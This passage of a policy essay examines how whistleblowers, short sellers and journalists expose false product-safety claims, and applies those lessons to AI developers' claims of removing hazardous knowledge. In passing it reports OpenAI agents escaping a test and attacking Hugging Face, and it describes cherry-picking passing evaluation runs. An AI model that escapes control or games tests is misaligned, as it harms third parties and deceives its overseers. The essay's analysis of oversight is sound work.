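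One insider's report could not have established all this, because the committee needed access to decades of test records and to the staff who wrote them. Daihatsu halted all shipments. The ministry inspected its headquarters and, in January 2024, moved to revoke the approvals of three small trucks. The ministry then checked the other current models and let shipments of each resume once it had confirmed that the model met the standards.

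Most of the current cars were acceptable even though the evidence for them was false. At both companies, the insiders exposed bad evidence, but someone else had to measure the products to find out which were defective. Similarly, proof that a developer rigged its test for leftover hazardous knowledge would not show how much of that knowledge an AI model still has.

### What an insider at an AI company could know

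Like Thakur, a developer's staff could hold internal results that contradict a public statement. Suppose a developer announces that its unlearned model scores 26% on hazardous biology questions, barely above guessing. An employee may know that the score rose to 55% in an internal relearning test and that the company left this result out of the model card. The log of that test would be strong evidence.

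Another employee might know that a data filter misses hazardous documents. Staff can check this by reading a random sample of what the filter let through. If they find three hazardous documents in a sample of 10,000, and the filter let through a billion, then roughly 300,000 hazardous documents went into training. An outsider without the training data can't make this estimate.

A team can also narrow an evaluation until the model passes. If a model fails a relearning test under nine settings out of ten, a team that tries ten settings at random has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one pass. It could then publish only a passing run. The result would be genuine, but only someone who had seen the other runs would know that it meant little.

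If the weights were open, evidence like this would be easier to confirm than Thakur's, which required inspectors to fly to India. Any competent laboratory could repeat the test once an employee named the setting under which the hazardous knowledge returns.

Fewer people are likely to know about a problem at an AI company, though, which makes a whistleblower less likely. Ranbaxy's fabrications involved scientists, regulatory staff and executives in many countries, whereas only ten people might know the full results of a filtering project. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of speaking up, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is 87% in a group of 100 and 18% in a group of ten. The 87% figure is probably too optimistic because colleagues' decisions are not independent, as the decades of silence at Daihatsu suggest.

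### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is the fullest analysis of its whistleblower provisions. The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts extra duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

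The threshold leaves out specialised biology models. Evo 2, whose developers rely on filtering as a safeguard, has about 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per unit of data, which puts its training at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/45 of the threshold.

Whom the act protects depends on what they report:

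| | Reporting a breach of the law, including SB 53 | Reporting a danger that may break no law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | "Covered employees": those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they must reasonably believe | That the company has broken the law | That a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety |
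| Whom they may tell | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

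The protection for reporting breaches of the law may be more useful for residual knowledge. SB 53 forbids large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. If a company says it removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model but its own tests show otherwise, its claim looks like such a statement, and any employee could report it to the authorities without estimating how many people might die.

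An employee who knows that hazardous knowledge remains in a model, but knows of no false statement by the developer, would have a harder case to make. The act excludes risks from publicly available information. A developer could argue that whatever its filter missed came from public documents, and the employee would have to argue that the model does more than repeat them.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief the board every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but the state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a company of this size. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law.

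### The late amendments

Early drafts of the bill protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed the last three groups, according to San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Outside evaluators also lost their protection. In the opinion piece *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that these evaluators are the best placed to oversee models, yet a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from warning even a regulator.

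Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that it was narrowed because AI companies feared for their trade secrets and public image, and because if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. The worry about trade secrets has some basis, since the details of a training filter could help competitors or people trying to get around it. But the attorney general is not a competitor, so this worry is a weak reason to bar a contractor from reporting to that office.

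On LawAI's reading, employees need only reasonable cause for their belief, not proof, and they can report breaches of the law before anyone is hurt. Critics overstate what is required. The Public Press describes employees as protected only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe, and one critic it quotes thinks they would have to "demonstrably prove" the damage in advance. The confusion probably comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which mostly requires actual harm. That definition determines which incidents a company must report and which employees are covered, not what those employees may disclose. LawAI still agrees with the critics that the threshold of 50 casualties will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate such a number for a new kind of risk. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a significant danger to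 even one person.

### Europe and Congress

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously. The Commission said at the time that legal protection against retaliation for such reports would start on 2 August 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors and even whistleblowers' relatives who work in the same field. Anyone can use the tool, but EU law will give little protection to an engineer who works in San Francisco.

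Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders may use it anyway if no American office has the expertise to understand their concerns. They cite an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey of AI company employees, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the initiative, and employees who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

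The main federal proposal is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress had apparently enacted none of these by early December 2026.

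Congress could also take protection away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override them too. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions survived. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that the senators began their talks largely because the whistleblower Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic.

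### Disclosures and dismissals in 2026

Coxon, an engineer, announced his departure in September 2026 in a series of posts that drew worldwide attention. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta replied at the hearing that their systems already improve people's lives and that they concentrate on safety (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Coxon also said that the companies don't know how to keep AI systems from pursuing goals nobody gave them (AFP, 2026, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*). Coxon has seen the work up close and his judgements may be right, but an inspector couldn't check them as the FDA checked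 Thakur's claims.

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to early reports, they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

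Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a *Fortune* commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives more of the researchers' side. All three advocate for AI whistleblowers, and they side with the researchers. By their account, Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes, while Balesni heard that he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which version is right. But the dispute does expose a gap in SB 53, whose list of protected recipients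 includes no private evaluators, even those the company has invited in.

Earlier cases were similar. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was her sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February.

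No public disclosure so far seems to have concerned knowledge that a developer said it had removed. The closest case is a lawsuit against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Kim alleges he had warned that xAI's neglect of safety virtually guaranteed unlawful acts, up to "proliferating weapons of mass destruction". Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and its parent SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim's complaint is about missing guardrails and safety testing, not a false claim of removal.

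This silence is weak evidence that such claims are true. Few developers make them in detail, and a report made internally or to the attorney general could stay confidential for years, as Thakur's complaint did.

### Defects that nobody inside has noticed

Thakur could report the fabrications because his team had spent months comparing files. Before that, none of his colleagues could have told the FDA how extensive the problem was. Likewise, an AI company that has not run a relearning test or read a sample of its filtered data may have no evidence for anyone to disclose.

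Companies can miss things far more conspicuous than residual knowledge. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. If so, an alert employee might have had something to report. But knowledge that a model never uses has no victim to complain about it, as Hugging Face did about the attack.

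Stronger whistleblower laws could make companies even less likely to run tests. A manager who expects a bad result, and knows that any employee may report it to the attorney general, has a reason not to commission the test.

SB 53 offers a partial remedy by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether further training brings hazardous knowledge back, skipping those tests breaks the law, and any employee can report that without knowing what the tests would have found. A promise to record every run would also make it harder to publish only the one run in ten that passed. But the promised test may be too weak to bring the knowledge back, in which case the company's records will be accurate and complete, and its employees will have nothing to report.

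## Short sellers and the financial reward for finding a defect

If nobody inside a company has noticed a defect, an outsider has to find it, usually at their own expense. Short selling is one of the few ways to earn that money back without the company's cooperation.

### How a short sale pays for an investigation

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Suppose an investor borrows 10,000 shares at $50 and sells them for $500,000. If the price drops to $40, buying them back costs $400,000, and the investor keeps $100,000 less the lender's fee. If the price climbs to $80, the investor loses $300,000. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit on how high a share price can rise.

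An investor who suspects a defect can investigate it, sell the shares short and then publish. Publishing matters because the price may not fall until other investors believe in the defect, and the lender charges fees in the meantime. Let C be the cost of an investigation, q the chance that it finds something convincing, V the value of the shares sold short, and d the fraction by which the price then falls. Ignoring fees, and assuming the investor sells short only after finding something, the work pays on average if

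q × V × d > C

In the example, V is $500,000. If an investigation costs $20,000 and one in four succeeds, the price must fall by more than 16% for the short seller to profit on average. With ten times as many shares, it would only need to fall by more than 1.6%. The harm to users affects the result only through d, so a short seller earns nothing from finding a dangerous defect that investors ignore.

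### Lumber Liquidators' flooring

Lumber Liquidators, an American retailer, sold Chinese-made laminate flooring labeled as meeting California's limit on formaldehyde, a gas that seeps out of the glue in pressed-wood boards and can cause cancer. California requires approved third parties to certify the makers of these boards.

The company's shares rose from $13 in 2011 to $119 in 2013 as its profit margins doubled, according to Green Building Advisor. Whitney Tilson, who ran a small hedge fund, found such margins suspicious in a business that sells a commodity. In November 2013 he told a group of money managers that he was betting against the company because he thought it was buying cheap timber illegally cut in Siberia. He apparently did not yet know about the formaldehyde. A column that Trading Game reposted says a whistleblower contacted him months later and told him the story was much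 bigger than illegal hardwood.

Others besides Tilson were investigating Lumber Liquidators. Hedge Fund Alpha (2015) credits the original case against the company to an investigative reporter, Roddy Boyd, and JLC's *How Bad Has 60-Minutes Trashed Lumber Liquidators?* points to a Bloomberg story in which a 25-year-old short seller uncovers the problem. This case would be hard to classify in a count that assigns each case to a single channel.

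The wider public found out on 1 March 2015, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast its own investigation. CBS had bought flooring in five states and had it tested in laboratories. Reuters' *Lumber Liquidators flooring fails safety tests* (2015) reported that only one of 31 samples met the formaldehyde standard and that some exceeded California's limit more than 13 times over. Richard Drury, a lawyer who was suing the company, told WGBH (2015) that every batch his side tested had failed, by six to seven times on average. CBS also had hidden-camera footage of factory managers admitting that some of the flooring did not comply. The company's shares fell by more than 25% the next day, according to HBSDealer's *For Lumber Liquidators, a ‘60 Minutes’ Moment*.

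Lumber Liquidators blamed short sellers and criticized the test. The laboratories had stripped off the surface layer and measured the core of the boards, whereas customers walk on intact flooring, whose surface traps some of the gas. The company's founder, Tom Sullivan, added that the law did not require it to test finished products this way. The point about intact flooring was a reasonable argument about danger in the home, because a board whose core exceeds California's limit can still release little gas into a living room. But it did little to defend the label, because the limit applies to the core.

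The Consumer Product Safety Commission had samples of the flooring tested, and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry used the results to estimate the health effects. In February 2016 it put the added risk at 2 to 9 cancer cases per 100,000 people. But it had used the wrong ceiling height because someone failed to convert feet to metres. The corrected estimate was 6 to 30 cases, about three times as high.

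Tilson had closed his position by then. That March he announced that he had shorted the shares again, and they fell 15% in late trading, according to *Shares of Lumber Liquidators Just Crashed After This Investor Shorted It, Again* (Shen, 2016).

His original suspicion about the timber was right. Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to import offences in 2015 and paid about $13 million. In 2016 it paid California $2.5 million over the formaldehyde. Its largest official penalty over the formaldehyde came in 2019, when it agreed to pay $33 million to settle federal charges that it had misled investors after the broadcast by assuring them that its flooring complied.

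Tilson stood to gain much less. Business Insider's *WHITNEY TILSON* reported that the position was 3% of his portfolio and would have earned his investors about $3 million if the company had gone bankrupt.

### St. Jude Medical's heart devices

The FDA had approved the pacemakers and other implanted heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. In 2016 the security firm MedSec concluded that these devices were poorly protected against tampering. Researchers who find such flaws usually tell the maker privately and give it time to fix them, often 90 days, before publishing. MedSec instead went to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling.

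Carson Block, who founded Muddy Waters, said MedSec approached him three months before the findings came out. He hired it as a consultant and agreed to pay a licensing fee plus a percentage of any profits, according to Lincoln Daily News (2016). The two firms published the findings on 25 August. Muddy Waters predicted a massive recall and potentially billions of dollars in losses, The Washington Times (2016) reported. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day and closed about 5% down.

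Five days later, a University of Michigan team that included device-security researchers and a cardiologist disputed part of the evidence. The report had presented certain error messages as proof of a successful attack on a heart device. The team reproduced the messages and found that they also appear when the device isn't properly plugged in (University of Michigan, *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security*, 2016). This removed one piece of evidence for the flaws but didn't show that the devices were secure. Muddy Waters stood by its conclusions, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*.

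St. Jude sued both firms in September for defamation, conspiracy, false advertising and manipulating the stock market. Its chief executive accused them in a statement of bypassing the "established channels" for reporting security concerns (Reuters, 2016). St. Jude's shares were then about 4% below their pre-report price. MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016) notes that Abbott Laboratories had already agreed to buy St. Jude for $25 billion. The expected takeover would have supported the share price, so the 4% drop probably understates investors' concern.

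In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the system had security vulnerabilities, and the company began to repair them. That August the agency approved an update to the firmware, or built-in software, of about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to receive the update. The FDA knew of no one harmed by the flaws.

MedSec had argued that St. Jude would not have acted on a private warning. This claim has some support, because in an April 2017 letter the FDA criticised the company for failing to account properly for risks described in a 2014 outside assessment. The short sellers were right that the devices needed repair, even though some of their evidence was flawed.

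### Good tests and bad incentives

In both cases, the prospect of a trading profit either helped fund work that the certifiers had not done or gave an outsider a reason to pursue it. The companies could not stop the work by refusing to cooperate. Short sellers also have some reason to be careful, because a wrong accusation can cost them money both in the market and in court. Although they have no official role, they exposed between a tenth and a seventh of the cases in the fraud data of Dyck and colleagues.

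But their profit depends on what other investors believe on the day they buy the shares back, and they can buy them back before anyone has checked. St. Jude's shares had their worst day before the Michigan team published. Exaggeration pays too. Tilson set a price target of $0 for Lumber Liquidators and said that its formaldehyde problem was "likely to be equivalent to asbestos", according to The Harlem Valley News' *Lumber Liquidators sold illegal flooring, ‘60 Minutes’ says*. Nothing in the federal health assessment supported that comparison. (The company did go bankrupt in 2024, after a slump in sales.)

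Short selling can also delay repairs. MedSec and Muddy Waters spent about three months preparing their trade and their report, roughly the time researchers normally give the maker to fix a flaw. Warning St. Jude would have endangered the trade, since the company could have announced a repair before the short sellers were ready. A company can give researchers another way to earn money by paying bounties for private reports of flaws, but only if it wants to hear about them.

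Lumber Liquidators complained bitterly about short sellers' motives, as companies in its position usually do. A short seller's motive is a good reason to repeat a measurement, but it doesn't change the amount of formaldehyde in a board. The Michigan researchers responded more usefully by trying the experiment themselves.

Others can repeat an experiment only if its method is published in detail. Publishing that detail is harmless for flooring, but for heart devices it could help an attacker, and for hazardous knowledge in an AI model it could help someone build a weapon. A short seller who wants the share price to fall sharply has a reason to publish the most alarming proof available. A responsible one would publish only test scores and show the rest to a government laboratory, but investors might not believe a claim they couldn't check.

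### AI companies with shares to sell

Until 2026 most leading AI developers had no publicly traded shares, so a short seller had little way to profit from evidence against them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. Anthropic followed on the Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but apparently had not sold shares to the public by early December. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for many years.

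Investors are already selling Anthropic short. The headline *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* suggests an ordinary reason. When a lockup expires, early shareholders can sell, and many traders expect the price to drop. In their fraud study, Dyck and colleagues took a rise in short interest as a sign of hidden wrongdoing, but that inference could easily be wrong here.

Prominent critics of the listing have also concentrated on money. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, complained that Anthropic's prospectus stopped at June and so left out a quarter in which growth had slowed sharply, according to 鲍, in *大空头Eisman质疑Anthropic"非常刻意"隐瞒最新财报，AI安全叙事遭遇信任危机*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the complaint is unfair because the company could not have prepared full results to the required standard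 in 26 days. The dispute was over figures that any analyst knows how to read, whereas few analysts could judge a relearning test.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing its business and its risks. The front of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. A prospectus is therefore closer to a supplier's declaration than to a certificate, though the penalties for a false prospectus are much heavier.

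Anthropic devotes 93 pages of its S-1 to risk factors. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the company warns that people might misuse its models to build weapons, and that it would suffer "if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". It also says that misuse in biology could do even more harm than the cyberattacks that have already happened. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

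Commentators disagree about how much such candour harms a company. The State of AI argued before the filing that short sellers and plaintiffs' lawyers could use a frank account of the danger against the company. Mowshowitz, who read the filing, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

A general warning is of little use to a short seller, though, because investors can hardly feel deceived by a safeguard's failure if the company told them it might fail. Lumber Liquidators got into trouble for stating that its flooring complied, a specific claim that a laboratory could test. The equivalent for AI would be a statement to investors that a named model lacks a specified body of knowledge. Neither Ortutay nor Nolan reports such a statement in Anthropic's prospectus.

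If a listed developer made such a statement, it might be more useful to the developer's own employees than to short sellers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million, and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. A safety engineer at Anthropic may therefore have become eligible for a financial reward and a second layer of protection in November. But a false statement generally counts as securities fraud only if a reasonable investor would think it important, so the engineer, like the short seller, needs investors to care whether the hazardous knowledge is gone.

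### Would the price fall far enough?

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). On the second day they fell at one point to five cents above the offer price (The Wall Street Journal, 2026, *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*). That was about 25% below the opening price, and there had been no news of a hidden defect.

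One advantage of a large company is that a short seller can take a large position without attracting notice, so a small fall in the share price can pay for the investigation. Suppose that testing a model properly costs $1 million, including experts and lawyers, and that one investigation in four finds a false claim. Each finding then costs $4 million on average, so someone who sells $100 million of shares short needs the price to fall by more than 4% to make a profit. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% on the first day, which would just cover the cost. A $100 million position would be huge in a small company, but few traders would notice it in Anthropic, which was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

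It is hard to see why Anthropic's shares would fall that far. A 4% fall would reduce the company's value by about $60 billion. A penalty like the $33 million that Lumber Liquidators paid would be about 0.002% of that value, so the loss would have to come from customers leaving or a government stopping sales. Customers might leave, since Anthropic appeals to businesses by emphasising safety, or they might decide that a model which knows more biology than advertised is no worse for writing software. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes the industry as still waiting to learn whether safety measures raise or lower a company's market value.

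A mandatory certificate would change this. If a developer could sell a model only with a valid certificate of removal, proof that the certificate was wrong would threaten the model's revenue, and short sellers would have a reason to pay for the tests. Lumber Liquidators stopped selling its Chinese laminate two months after the broadcast. A voluntary statement in a model card may have little effect on sales whether or not it is true.

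Access is a further obstacle. CBS could buy flooring in a shop, but an outsider cannot freely run a relearning test on Anthropic's closed Claude models. A short seller would probably need help from an insider, as Tilson did. In the United States, that is legally risky if the insider shares confidential information for personal benefit. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared an analyst whose clients had sold their shares after a former insurance executive told him about a fraud. The Court reasoned that the insiders wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from telling him. Paying an engineer for an unpublished test result would be very different, because the engineer would gain from it. Even if the tip were lawful, the short seller would partly be passing on what a whistleblower had found.

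The models that outsiders can test most easily tend to offer short sellers the smallest profit. Alphabet and Meta have both released open-weight models, but they earn most of their money from advertising, and a defect in a free model would hardly affect their share prices. Evo 2, the biology model with filtered training data, came from a collaboration led by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, which has no shares. The chipmaker Nvidia contributed to the project, but investors don't value Nvidia for Evo 2's knowledge of viruses. Even if testing Evo 2 cost no more than the $80 or so that Maiwald and colleagues needed for their protein models, an investigator would need some reason other than short selling to do it.

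## Journalists who tested the product or the certifier

A newspaper can expose a defect whether or not the news would move a share price. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, had no publicly traded shares when *The Wall Street Journal* exposed it in 2015, so a short seller could not have profited from the same discovery.

### Theranos and its certified laboratory

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and said its technology could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The company began selling tests to the public in 2013, and investors valued it at about $9 billion the following year. Its laboratory held a valid federal certificate, which American medical laboratories need under a law known as CLIA. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) administers the law, and inspectors check staff, records and quality control about every two years.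 In practice, a laboratory did not need FDA approval for a testing device that it built itself and used only in-house.

Patients could learn little about Theranos's device from the certificate. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who broke the story, writes in his book *Bad Blood* that a state inspector who visited in 2013 saw a room of commercial machines but not the separate room that held Theranos's own.

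The first outsiders to doubt Theranos noticed how little it had disclosed about its technology, but they had no evidence of a wrong result. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, pointed out in a medical journal in February 2015 that Theranos had published almost nothing in the scientific literature. Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, read Holmes's account of the technology in a magazine, thought it too vague to believe, and told Carreyrou.

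Carreyrou learned more from three former employees. Adam Rosendorff had directed the laboratory, and Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung were junior staff who had resigned in 2014 over the device's poor performance in quality checks. Carreyrou also tried the product himself, having blood drawn for both Theranos and LabCorp, an established competitor. Theranos marked four of his values as abnormal that LabCorp found normal, while LabCorp marked two cholesterol values as high that Theranos had reported as fine. The comparison was weak evidence because it covered only one person and results from any two laboratories differ a little, but it required no cooperation from Theranos.

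The article appeared in October 2015. Citing former employees, it reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos used its own device for only about 15 of the roughly 200 kinds of test it sold, and that some staff doubted the device's accuracy. Theranos called the reporting baseless and blamed disgruntled former employees.

By then the company's lawyers, led by David Boies, had spent months threatening the newspaper and the people they suspected of talking to it. The *Journal* did not name Shultz, but Theranos guessed he was a source, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the *Journal*, had invested about $125 million in Theranos but refused Holmes's requests to stop the story.

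### What the inspectors added

Cheung complained to CMS in September 2015, and its inspectors arrived later that month. The article had not yet come out, so it can't have prompted their visit, although Carreyrou's enquiries may have encouraged Cheung to write. The visit was formally a recertification survey, according to Engadget's *US government says Theranos lab jeopardizes patients' health* (2016), so it was part of the ordinary process for keeping the certificate. But as at Ranbaxy's plant, an insider had told the inspectors where to look.

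The reporters had testimony that the device was unreliable and seldom used, but they could not measure how often it was wrong. The inspectors could read the laboratory's records, and they found that Theranos devices often failed the company's own accuracy requirements, including for a test to help detect cancer (*Journal* story, summarised in KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*). Fortune (2016) reported that the laboratory had also kept testing patients despite erratic quality-control results, and that 81 patients received inadequately controlled hematology results in one six-month period.

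CMS concluded in January 2016 that the hematology failures put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The official definition, given in The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016), covers practices that have caused or are likely to cause serious harm. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that inspectors had found hematology failures in only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories. Theranos replied that the finding applied to only one area of the laboratory, according to KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*.

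CMS published its letter but withheld the detailed findings, so the public still knew very little about what had gone wrong. The agency told a reporter that it could release the findings only after approving the company's plan of correction (KQED, *How Theranos Put Patients in Immediate Jeopardy*). The *Journal* obtained them anyway. It also reported that CMS considered the correction plan inadequate and intended to impose sanctions (Parloff, 2016, *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public*).

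In May 2016 the *Journal* reported that Theranos had voided every result from its own device for 2014 and 2015. The company withdrew the results because it could no longer vouch for any of them, though nobody had shown that all of them were wrong. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate that July, almost three years after Theranos began selling tests to the public.

Dyck and colleagues would probably have credited this case to employees, because the article cited them, and that would leave out most of what Carreyrou did.

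### A hip implant that did not exist

In Europe, the maker of a medical implant pays a private company, called a notified body, to certify that the implant meets EU safety requirements. The implant can then carry the CE mark and be sold across the EU. PIP's breast implants had carried that mark. After the PIP scandal, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and the *Daily Telegraph* decided to test the notified bodies.

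The reporters invented a Chinese manufacturer called Changi, with a website and a brochure for an all-metal hip. They based the hip's design on one that DePuy recalled in 2010 after metal debris from wear destroyed tissue around some patients' joints. They stressed at every meeting that their hip was metal-on-metal, according to the BMJ text quoted in Econsalut's *Inseguretat+Ineficàcia en un pack* (2012). They visited 14 notified bodies, and only four raised concerns about the implant, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk.

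EVPÚ, a Slovak body that mainly assessed electrical products, went furthest. *UK daily investigates Slovak licensing body* (Cuprik, 2012) reports that the journalists signed a contract and paid half of the €2,750 fee. EVPÚ then read their dossier, marked the pages describing the product and its main features "OK", corrected the font, and asked for some missing sections and manufacturing documents. The *Telegraph* said EVPÚ had promised a certificate, but EVPÚ never issued one.

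EVPÚ replied that the newspaper had misleadingly edited its secret video and that the journalists never sent the test protocols the contract required. It added that it could not have compared the hip with DePuy's because it was not allowed to search the European database of dangerous devices. EVPÚ's government supervisor inspected it a week after the story and concluded that it had reviewed the product correctly. The supervisor had earlier described EVPÚ's dealings with the reporters as non-binding "consultations", according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia accused of licensing dangerous replacement joints made in Asia* (2012).

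Other certification bodies promised less. An employee of ITC, a Czech body, was filmed promising not to create obstacles and saying that ITC was "on the side of the manufacturer". ITC, too, complained about the editing. In Budapest, an employee of SGS advised the reporters on how to market the Chinese hip as European. SGS said its technical review would have caught the problem and the hip would not have received a CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. A Hungarian inquiry found that no body in Hungary had issued a certificate, signed a contract or even made an offer (Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*).

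Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* therefore overstates what happened when it reports that Slovak and Czech bodies "provisionally granted" approval. SGS may be right that a later review would have kept the hip from being approved. EVPÚ's defence is weaker because it had already read the pages describing a design with a notorious history and found nothing to question. The manufacturer would have supplied the missing test protocols, and a dishonest one could have faked those too, as Ranbaxy did.

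### A net from a bag of mandarins

The Dutch consumer programme *Radar* broadcast the other famous test of notified bodies in December 2014. The test is often associated with the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2018. It preceded that investigation and inspired it, according to Lenzer (2018), in *Medical device industry*.

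Jet Schouten, a reporter at *Radar*, received a letter from a woman whose plastic mesh, implanted to treat a prolapse, was causing her severe pain. Schouten found women around the world with similar stories, but the Dutch government said it had received no complaints. In ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), Schouten recalls that the team bought a bag of mandarins, cut up the net, photographed it and presented it to notified bodies as a new mesh. According to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*, the team also supplied a fake literature review and claimed that the net was equivalent to meshes already on sale. Schouten says the team was told there were no problems with selling it.

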